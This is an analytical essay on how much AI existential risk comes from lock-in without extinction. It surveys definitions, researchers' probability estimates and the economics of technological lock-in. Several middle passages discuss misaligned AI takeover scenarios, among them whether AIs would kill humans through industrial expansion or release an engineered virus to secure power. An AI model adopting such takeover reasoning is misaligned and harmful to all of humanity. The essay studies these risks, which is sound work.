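# AI lock-in without extinction: how much of existential risk it accounts for, and what the history of path dependence shows

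## Extinction, lock-in and path dependence

Advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity's long-term prospects by killing everyone. It could also do so with people still alive, if power, values or institutions settle into a bad form that nobody ever undoes. Researchers count both outcomes as existential catastrophes. Much of the concern about the second focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can, because institutions run by AGI might no longer depend on people who age, die and change their minds. The terms used to discuss these risks come partly from philosophy and partly from economics, and writers use many of them loosely.

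### Existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) sorted these catastrophes by what remains afterwards: no humans (extinction), no civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or an intact civilisation stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described the collapse as people reduced for ever to foraging in a ruined environment, and the dystopia as "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

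An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise, and existential risk is the chance of such an event. Ord deliberately left the threshold for such a catastrophe vague. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes him as including cases where minor kinds of flourishing or a remote chance of recovery remain.

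Humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe, because nearly everything at stake lies in the future. Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That allows about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each, more than a million for every person alive today. He cites Derek Parfit, who thought the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. Only the war that kills everyone prevents all later generations. But a regime that ruled those generations badly would spoil the same lives that extinction would prevent, and a world that stayed small and poor forever would lose most of them.

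This reasoning depends on assumptions that Bostrom states: lives are usually worth having, their value adds up, and a life counts the same whenever it happens. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that some theories of population ethics may not treat the absence of future people as a great loss, and that people who care far more about suffering than about happiness may not regret extinction much either. She expects that even they would probably class a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. For anyone with such views, outcomes in which people survive make up a larger share of existential risk, even before considering any evidence about AI.

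The event does not have to look like a disaster either. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, summarises Ord's three kinds of dystopia: worlds that a small group enforces on the rest, worlds that people do not want but cannot coordinate to leave, and worlds that people want because they are mistaken. A world that commits itself forever to one fundamentalist religion could be of the last kind. If humanity could do far better than it does now, permanently keeping the world as it is would also be such an event. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but harms the child later.

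### Lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as becoming locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having any real probability. The uncertainty is that of a very well informed observer, not of ordinary people. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours, but still treats things like the weather as random.

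A lock-in can happen without most people noticing. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has taken over the world and a resistance movement that still hopes to overthrow it. Powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Under the uncertainty definition, the lock-in happened at the takeover, regardless of the resistance's hopes.

Ord had described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this wording because it doesn't specify who would find change impossible. A dictator, for example, could relent tomorrow. The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same point in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He counts rulers who could change their society but never will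 among the central cases of lock-in, and a definition based on impossibility excludes them. He calls the uncertainty definition the best he knows. Its inventors admit, however, that it counts as locked in both a society that rashly freezes its first guess about how to live and one that has thought for centuries and is now unlikely to change its mind.

Lock-in is a large, lasting reduction in the range of ways some feature of the world could turn out. It can be good or bad, and extinction is an extreme form of it. A *non-extinction lock-in* is one that people survive but that is bad and permanent enough to count as an existential catastrophe. *Entrenchment* is a looser word for any process that makes an existing arrangement harder to change, whether or not the arrangement becomes permanent.

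### Path dependence

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of past events and not only on present conditions. The side of the road a country drives on is a mild example, because either side would work and drivers keep to the one that earlier drivers chose. Economists have studied the same pattern in technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them.

Most path dependence has no bearing on the far future. MacAskill sets three conditions for the kind that does, which he calls persistent path dependence. The effect must be one that could easily not have occurred, it must be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifetime, and it must change how good we expect the future to be, in a direction we can predict. The convention of driving on the left or the right meets the first condition but fails the third, however long it lasts.

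MacAskill wrote the conditions in answer to a common objection, that preventing extinction is the only way to have a lasting effect on the distant future. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* raises this objection, noting that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, now talk more about dangers such as extreme concentration of power. The post's author finds this confusing because it seems extremely hard to predictably affect what the world looks like in trillions of years. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that values and institutions might lock in during this century.

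Part of MacAskill's reply is that extinction is less special than it looks. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years remaining. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who lives here, and to call that an improvement we have to compare one civilisation with another, as we do when we prefer a free society to a dictatorship. These estimates are one philosopher's guesses, and much of the argument depends on them. But even if the numbers are wrong, the objector needs a reason to trust the first comparison and not the second.

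### Centuries, for ever, and fewer possibilities

Discussions of lock-in often fail to distinguish between lasting for centuries, lasting for ever, and narrowing what can still happen. Formation Research defines lock-in by stability alone, as a feature of the world that stays the same for a long time, and accepts that the Pyramids of Giza therefore qualify after about 4,500 years. But the Pyramids have done little to narrow what can still happen.

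Narrowing can also happen when nothing visible stays the same. MacAskill considers what would follow if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligent AI. The system of government might change beyond recognition in either case, but which country came to dominate could still shape how good the future was. For Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, value lock-in can also end, provided it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to the value of the long-run future. Their example is values that hold until our descendants meet aliens a billion years from now.

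Four cases pull these properties apart.

| Case | Lasts for centuries? | Lasts for ever? | Narrows the long-run future? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global dictatorship that falls after 300 years | Yes | No | Only if it leaves permanent effects | No, if people recover |
| AI takeover that leaves humans alive | Probably | Possibly | Yes, if it lasts | Depends on what the AI systems do |
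| Permanent, good constitution | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Endless cycle of boom and collapse | Yes, as a cycle | Yes, by assumption | Yes | Yes |

The dictatorship is terrible for those who live under it, but 300 years is less than a millionth of Bostrom's billion. In its tenth year, though, nobody knows that it will fall. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, consider a world regime from which there is only a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since we have the same reasons to avoid it. But if people do escape, the term is odd because the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected* value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability. Under this definition,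 the takeover counts as a catastrophe on the day it happens, and a later liberation counts as a separate, very good event. This works well for deciding what to prevent, but keeping the word "permanently" in the definition makes it simpler to measure how much of the risk comes from lock-in. The takeover is then an event that brings a risk of existential catastrophe, and the size of that risk depends on the chance that the regime never ends.

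In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems (ones whose goals differ from what people intended) seize effectively all power from humans. People might survive in much the way chimpanzees have survived us. Ord remarked to Fitch that chimpanzees, despite their intelligence, are at our mercy. Greaves argues that, from an impartial standpoint, a takeover need not be a catastrophe if the new dominant beings had rich and good lives, or created large numbers of others who did. MacAskill thinks AI systems would probably go on to build a growing civilisation, so calling the takeover bad in the long run means judging their civilisation worse than ours. He suspects most readers would make that judgement.

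How many futures count as extinction depends on the definition, and Bostrom's differs from the usual one. He uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a takeover in which every human died and the machines carried on might not be extinction in his sense. He has a separate class, "flawed realization", for futures that reach advanced technology and then waste most of its promise. Most people would call the death of every human extinction, and the definition of non-extinction lock-in given above is consistent with that, because it requires that people survive.

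The constitution example shows that permanence is not bad in itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that we might want to enshrine some basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from ever locking in. They are most drawn to institutions that resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. But the example assumes that the constitution is good. In practice someone has to decide what deserves to be permanent, and the worry is that we are poor judges of this. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a dismal future that looked wonderful at the time.

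If civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers, no single condition persists, so a definition of lock-in that required an unchanging state would miss this cycle, as MacAskill notes. The cycle still narrows the range of futures to those in which civilisation never reaches what Bostrom calls technological maturity, which is close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Bostrom lists "recurrent collapse" among the existential catastrophes, but doubts that it would recur for ever. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down civilisation every time, too weak to kill everyone, and unaffected by anything the survivors learned. The longer the period, the more likely it is that the cycle ends because civilisation either advances beyond it or fails to recover.

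### The exit rate

Bostrom's doubt about cycles applies to any lasting arrangement, and there is a simple way to put numbers on it. The *exit rate* is the probability per unit of time that the arrangement ends. Statisticians call it the hazard rate. Suppose that a world regime has an exit rate of 1% a century, and that this never changes. Its chance of surviving one century is 0.99, its chance of surviving two is 0.99 × 0.99, and its chance of surviving a hundred is

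0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A regime with a 99% chance of surviving any given century has about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Its subjects would have every reason to think it permanent. But at the same rate, its chance of lasting a million years is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

The exit rate need not stay constant. MacAskill describes rulers who use ten secure years to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If the exit rate falls fast enough, the regime may never end. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also observe that if society has some fixed chance each year of *entering* a stable state, we should expect it to end up in one given enough time. MacAskill compares this to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but still comes to rest. A turbulent past therefore does not prove that the future will stay open. However, the argument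 holds only if there are states with an exit rate close to zero, and it does not show whether the one we reach will be bad.

A bad regime can also end without anyone being rescued. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a totalitarian regime that rules the earth for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and kills everyone. They place the existential catastrophe at the beginning of the regime, when the chance of escape disappeared. We need to know how often bad arrangements give way to something better while there are still people to benefit.

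The share of existential risk from AI that comes from lock-in without extinction depends on how long a tyranny or a bad set of values would last, as well as how likely AI is to produce one. Extinction is permanent, so it counts in full as soon as it happens, whereas a tyranny counts only if it also lasts. Two researchers who agree exactly on the chance of a tyranny could therefore give very different shares because one expects it to fall within a few centuries and the other expects it never to fall. They disagree about exit rates, meaning how often locked-in states end over a given period. There is at least some evidence on this: how long entrenched technologies, institutions and regimes have lasted so far, what ended them, and whether AI would prevent them from ending in the same ways.

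## What researchers have estimated

Few researchers have published enough numbers to work out what share of existential risk from AI comes from outcomes in which people survive. Paul Christiano comes closest. He heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, and helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. In 2023 he gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

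### Christiano's 46%

The 46% has three parts:

- AI takeover, 22%. Most humans die in half of these cases (11 points).
- Most humans die for some other reason during a period of rapid change, such as a more destructive war, 9%.
- Humanity ruins its prospects in some other way, for example through a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or "driving ourselves crazy", 15%.

Mass death therefore makes up 20 of the 46 percentage points, and the other 26, or 57% of the total, don't involve it. The share without extinction is probably higher, because Christiano meant more than half by "most humans", and some of the outcomes in the 20 points would leave survivors. But a takeover might also kill most people after the ten years, and the 20 points don't include that.

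It's also unclear how much of the 46% is risk from AI. Christiano wouldn't say that people killed by some other new technology had died "from AI", even if AI had sped up its invention. Excluding those deaths, which account for 9 points, raises the share of the risk that involves no mass death to 26 of 37, about 70%. If only takeovers count, that share falls to half. He also allows that a takeover might not lead to an objectively terrible future, so some takeovers without mass death may not be existential catastrophes.

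Christiano warned readers not to rely on any of these figures. He suggested treating them as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only one of them, the 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, had much to do with his job, and he advised against deferring even to that. He had thought about the rest in passing, including the 15 points for other kinds of failure. Halving those points would lower the share without mass death from 57% to 48%, and doubling them would raise it to 67%.

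Other people who have estimated both doom and extinction give extinction a different share of the total. One commenter on Christiano's estimates put "doom" at 31% and the death of everyone at 15–20%, so between a third and a half of the bad outcomes would leave survivors. He was more sceptical than Christiano that anything except a takeover could derail the world. He also suspected that their numbers were similar mainly because such numbers carry little information. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, which leaves at most a quarter of his doom estimate for other outcomes.

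Christiano has since become much more worried about takeover. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, which Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, he said the risk of a takeover within three years was high, and "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. Days later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which he had recently joined.

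These newer figures cover takeovers with and without survivors. Christiano told the Toronto audience that many people would quite likely die in a takeover, but that it would end human self-determination even if they didn't. A higher chance of takeover alone makes little difference to the share of risk without mass death, which depends far more on what happens to people after a takeover. If takeover rose from 22 points to 50, half of takeovers still involved mass death, and the other parts of his 2023 estimate stayed the same, that share would be 40 of 74 points, or 54%.

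### Would a takeover kill everyone?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all living people in expectation. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover. People who willingly become digital copies of themselves ("uploads") don't count as dead, but people whom an AI rewires into someone else without their consent do.

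He accepts that AI systems with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. They might boil the oceans, for instance, or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and require the AI systems to give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

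A very weak motive to keep people alive might therefore be enough. It could come from training, or from trade with others who care about humans, such as aliens that the AI systems meet later. Greenblatt puts the chance of some such motive at about 85%. He allows a 20% chance that a weak motive fails to save people because the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs, or neglects to act on the motive. That leaves roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a weak motive saves people. The odds improve a little more because the AI might have a much stronger motive or might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

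AI systems might also kill people to win or keep power, and failed takeover attempts could kill many more. Or they might aim to do something to people that amounts to killing them, perhaps because training left them with strange goals about humans.

| Cause of death, given a takeover | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
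| Active wish to kill or transform people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion has not killed everyone | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die in expectation |

The extinction column adds up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 points and brings expected deaths to about 50% of people.

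In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at perhaps 25%. If he meant extinction from industrial expansion alone, his total for extinction would rise to about a third. On either reading, his estimates imply that most takeovers would leave survivors. In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%, and he mostly agrees with Greenblatt about deaths. Together those views imply about a 9% chance of extinction by takeover and a 26% chance of a takeover with survivors.

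Many critics think that AI systems wouldn't care about people even slightly. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a truly indifferent AI would destroy all life that began on Earth, partly because the biosphere holds a lot of usable energy. Greenblatt agrees, so the dispute is over how likely such indifference is. One reader of the Redwood Research essay put the chance of AI systems caring even a little at no more than 10–15%. He allowed about 1% for preferences left by training, about 1% for trade with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5–10% for aliens. In his view, developers could make an AI care about people in the right way only if their alignment work went very well, and then there would be no takeover. If he is right, at least 85% of takeovers would end in extinction.

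His argument is strong against the hope that an AI will happen to have our values, but weaker against Greenblatt's argument. Greenblatt's requires only a partial failure, in which training gives an AI many goals and one of the minor ones is to leave people alone. Nobody knows how often training would produce such an AI.

Another commenter doubted that caring slightly would lead an AI to spend even a slight fraction of its resources on us. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. A billionth of everything within reach could still be a whole galaxy, and an AI might prefer the galaxy to keeping us alive. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a small fraction of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. People often have motives like this. Even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't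 kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thought this described humans and parliaments better than AI systems trained by trial and error. I think this is the disagreement that matters most, because if AI systems weigh each galaxy separately, it hardly helps that keeping us alive would take only a small fraction of their resources.

Killing people might also help an AI take over. One commenter argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about missile launches, sabotage or a rival AI. Once there were enough robots to do without humans, releasing an engineered virus would make the rest of its takeover much easier, the commenter said. Greenblatt answered that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI gaining power gradually could lose more than it gained by provoking a fight. But people who stage coups usually need a population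 to rule and foreigners to trade with, and an AI may need neither, so past coups are a poor guide to whether an AI would kill people.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects to the middle of Greenblatt's range. He expects either few deaths or nearly total ones. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and an AI would then have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids hold death tolls down until they fail, after which deaths soar. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, of which about half kill everyone on board and few kill around half. His estimates are:

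- 29% that everyone dies, or that a tiny fraction survive in zoo-like conditions
- 8% that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people
- 63% that it kills fewer than 1%

Levin calculates that about 89% of people die in expectation if there is a takeover. That figure fits only if nearly all of the 63% are cases without a takeover, so he seems to consider a bloodless takeover very unlikely. Someone could accept that outcomes are all-or-nothing and still think that most takeovers kill hardly anyone. His 29% also includes both extinction and cases where a few people are held in permanent captivity, which would be lock-in without extinction.

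MacAskill is more optimistic about survival than Greenblatt. In the comments on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, he estimated that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that the species survives past 2100 is above 50% and perhaps 80% or more. This figure isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's, because 2100 is much earlier than Greenblatt's 300-year limit. MacAskill also estimates that sustaining present civilisation would take about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources.

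### A third of the variance

MacAskill also gives a broader estimate in his Forethought essay on persistent path dependence. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of developments such as AGI-run institutions and concentrated power, rather than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Because this is an estimate of variance, not probability, it doesn't show that most existential risk comes from lock-in without extinction.

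Variance measures how widely the possible values of the future spread around their average. If an event has probability *p*, and the future is worth *d* less on average when it happens, then learning whether it happens reduces the expected variance by

*p*(1 − *p*)*d*².

Suppose that extinction is worth 0, the best feasible future is worth 100, and futures in which we survive are worth 80 on average. Learning whether a 5% risk of extinction comes true removes 0.05 × 0.95 × 80² = 304 units of variance in the future's value. Suppose also that one of two countries will dominate the world, that each is equally likely to do so, and that the future would be worth 60 under one and 100 under the other. Learning which country wins removes 0.5 × 0.5 × 40² = 400 units. This is more than learning about extinction removes, but neither country's victory would destroy most of the future's value, so the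 contest adds nothing to existential risk.

The estimate also depends on MacAskill's view that another species or aliens might replace us. If each has about a 50% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is 25%. Preventing extinction is then worth about 75% less than if nobody could replace us, assuming the replacements do as well as we would. Because the formula squares the loss, extinction's contribution to the variance falls to a sixteenth, from 304 units to 19. Someone who doubts that anyone would replace us could agree with MacAskill about AI and still give extinction much more weight than he does.

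In the 2026 comments, he gave less than a 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and more than a 50% chance of one that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation. The first figure leaves out cases in which AI kills everyone and settles space itself, and the second includes changes for the better, so dividing one by the other doesn't give lock-in's share of existential risk.

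### What the surveys asked

In 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other"; 75 replied. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". Individual researchers disagreed widely, and their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI taking control of the future, and the median total for those three was 50%. The answers are six years old, and they don't separate extinction from survival, because the scenarios describe how a catastrophe comes about and people could survive or die out in any of them.

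Larger surveys have usually combined extinction with disempowerment. In 2023 the Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked its 2,778 participants about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who answers 10% might mean 9% extinction and 1% disempowerment, or the reverse. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues also criticise the survey. They argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied experts' views are.

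In a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI, while 3.9% named the concentration of power and 4% named alignment and control. These answers don't measure how likely researchers thought each outcome was. Someone can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation. Someone can also worry about a few companies controlling AI without predicting that they will control it forever.

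A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders has the same problem as the 2023 survey. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, asked participants beforehand for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to publication, answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their comments show that they interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that this might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

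A permanent human dictatorship also fits the question badly. Nearly everyone would be powerless, but a human would still be in charge, so respondents might reasonably have left it out. Yet they were worried about it, and 73% wanted more resources for preventing AI-enabled takeovers by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state. They leaned slightly towards devoting fewer resources to misaligned AI takeover. Those answers concern where extra effort would help most, though, and a less likely problem can deserve more effort because few people work on it.

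The choice of participants may have influenced the result. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had given them widely read memos promoting work on human takeovers. He also objected that the organisers then reported the participants' agreement as the view of the field's leaders. He guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the event selected for certain views, but thought many participants had answered before reading the memos. Even without the memos, 59 people at a meeting about existential risk wouldn't be a representative sample of AI researchers.

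The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise, did ask about extinction by itself. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of its experts and skilled forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between about one in a million and 37%. To calculate the share, the same people would also have to estimate the chance that humanity survives in a permanently bad state, including one run by other humans. No survey has yet published both estimates, so estimates of the share still rely on a few individuals' guesses.

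## How increasing returns lock in a technology, and how such lock-ins end

Any estimate of how long a bad arrangement would last has to start from arrangements that have already lasted. Economists have studied several technologies that stayed in use long after the reasons for choosing them had gone, including a keyboard from 1873 and a railway gauge inherited from horse-drawn coal carts. The stakes are tiny compared with those of a permanent dictatorship, but economists can explain fairly precisely how these arrangements took hold, and some of them have since ended. Economists usually use "lock-in" to mean only that a market has settled on one option and no user would gain by switching alone, a situation that need not be permanent.

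### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the standard model and presented it in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before it came out as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Economists were used to diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power, for instance, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, which leaves room for other kinds of power. Arthur asked what happens when a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, as many now suspect AI systems do.

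Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, each when an old machine wears out. They pick whichever technology pays more at that moment and keep it. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, the other half, the S-types, prefer B, and the two types arrive in random order. Nobody owns or promotes either technology or thinks about what later adopters will do.

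The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives the usual worked example in an encyclopedia article on path dependence. Adopters get 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of the one they choose. If A already has nA adopters and B has nB, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.1 × nA | 8 + 0.1 × nB |
| S-type | 8 + 0.1 × nA | 10 + 0.1 × nB |

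At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B is equally likely to go up or down by one with each arrival. An S-type chooses A once 8 + 0.1 × nA is more than 10 + 0.1 × nB, which happens when A leads by more than 20. From then on both types choose A, and B never gets another customer. If B gets 21 ahead, the same thing happens to A.

Call A's current lead x. Call the two points of no return nS (here 21, where S-types defect to A) and nR (here −21, where R-types defect to B). The chance that A wins is

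(x − nR) / (nS − nR) = (x + 21) / 42.

On a fair walk, A's chance of winning at any lead is the average of its chances one step up and one step down, so it rises in a straight line from 0 at nR to 1 at nS. The chance is 50% at the start, 74% with a lead of 10 and 98% with a lead of 20. The online note *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* swaps the two barriers in its formula, which would give the leader the smaller chance.

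If A and B start level, one of them locks in after an average of 21 × 21 = 441 adopters. This assumes that when A leads by exactly 20, S-types are indifferent but still choose B, and that R-types likewise still choose A when B leads by 20. If they toss a coin instead, the average is about 414. In a run that A wins after exactly 441 adopters, A has 231 and B has 210 when the outcome becomes certain, a nearly even split of 52% to 48%.

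Chance has this much influence only if tastes are almost balanced. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* also gives a formula for an uneven mix of types. From a level start, A wins about 70% of the time if 51% of arrivals are R-types, and more than 98% of the time if 55% are. So even where returns increase, a technology's dominance is weak evidence that it won by accident.

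### What a rival has to offer

Once A has won, B's position keeps getting worse. When A leads by 21, an S-type who chose B would lose only 0.1. At a lead of 100 the loss is 8, and at 1,000 it is 98. A subsidy of 0.2 would reopen the contest on the first day but soon be useless. Arthur therefore advised governments with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the outset. He also warned that governments often can't tell which technology will turn out best, and that exploring many unknown ones is expensive.

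But the example assumes that every new adopter adds another 0.1 forever, and few real technologies can work that way. Suppose instead that the bonus stops growing at 100 adopters, when it has reached 10. A then never gives an S-type more than 18 or an R-type more than 20, so a newcomer with no users can win over either type by offering more than that, even if A has a million users. With the original payoffs and a million users of A, the newcomer would have to offer S-types more than 100,008.

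Arthur himself noted that if returns level off, the two technologies can end up sharing the market. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, reached a similar result with a more realistic version of the model, in which most adopters only slightly prefer one technology. They switched off the increasing returns at various points in their simulations and concluded that there is no lock-in without further returns to stabilise it. A big lead therefore makes an arrangement permanent only if something keeps rewarding people for joining the majority or punishing them for leaving it.

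### Why the whole outlasts its parts

The economic historian Paul David brought the subject to wide attention with the story of the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, named three conditions that together hold a technology in place:

- Its parts have to fit each other. A typewriter is worth little to an office that can't find typists who know its keyboard.
- It has increasing returns. Every office that buys QWERTY machines gives typists another reason to learn QWERTY, and every typist who learns it gives offices another reason to buy.
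- People have made durable investments in it. A typist who has learned one keyboard can't cheaply exchange the skill for another.

Durable equipment alone would hold a technology in place only until the equipment wore out. Puffert points out that no track or rolling stock from the early nineteenth century is still running, yet the gauge of that period is still in use. Railways almost never replace all their track and wheels at once, so each new part has to match the old parts around it. Similarly, an institution can stay the same through a complete change of personnel if each newcomer has to fit in with everyone already there, so it may not soften as the people who run it die.

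QWERTY met all three conditions by the 1890s. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had rearranged an alphabetical keyboard because the metal arms of his machine kept jamming, and the gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. David estimates that the United States still had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs that didn't jam followed, some with more sensible layouts. But when touch typing appeared late in that decade, its teachers used Remington's keyboard. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, and more easily than typists could retrain, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY too.

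In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Galbraith and Kay argue that the QWERTY layout was designed deliberately, as part of a strategy to protect intellectual property, rather than arising by accident. That would change our view of how QWERTY began, but it wouldn't explain why people still use it on machines without metal arms.

### Could anyone have avoided the loss?

In the first example neither technology is better for everyone, so the outcome does no great harm. Arthur used a second example to show that a market can also lock in the worse option. In this example, all adopters have the same tastes. A gives each adopter a benefit of 10, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, while B gives 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter of B. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the second, and no one adopts B. If people had adopted B instead, its benefit would have matched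 A's after 30 adopters. The first 100 adopters get a total benefit of 1,495 from A and would have got 1,885 from B.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this literature, replied in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that whoever owns B could pay early adopters to take it and recover the money from later ones. Arthur's own numbers make this look cheap. The first adopter of B needs 6 to make up the difference, the second needs 5.7, and after 20 adopters nobody needs anything. The subsidies total 63, while 100 adopters gain 390 between them. For a lasting loss, someone has to know that B is better, and everyone who knows has to pass up the profit.

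They went on to sort path dependence into three degrees:

- *First-degree:* an early choice has lasting effects and does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left one day and keeps doing so for life.
- *Second-degree:* the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time, and changing course now costs more than it's worth.
- *Third-degree:* a better option was known and feasible, its benefits exceeded all the costs of getting there, and people still didn't take it.

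Liebowitz and Margolis argued that only third-degree path dependence conflicts with standard economics, and they doubted that anyone had found a real case. In their view, staying put is efficient if the difficulty of getting everyone to move together outweighs the benefit of moving, however much people dislike the arrangement.

The main reply is that people rarely know the payoffs while acting on them is still cheap. Suppose that 100 people have adopted A before anyone learns how good B could become. A now pays 20, and the subsidy needed to get B started has risen from 63 to about 435. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that Arthur's model was meant for such cases of limited information, and Puffert notes that David had already argued in 1987 that lock-in can come too early for anyone to know where each path leads. Liebowitz and Margolis can accept all this and call the result second-degree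 path dependence. In answering his critics, David also objected to judging a path by where it ends. He thought it was right to compare whole alternative histories, which is much harder.

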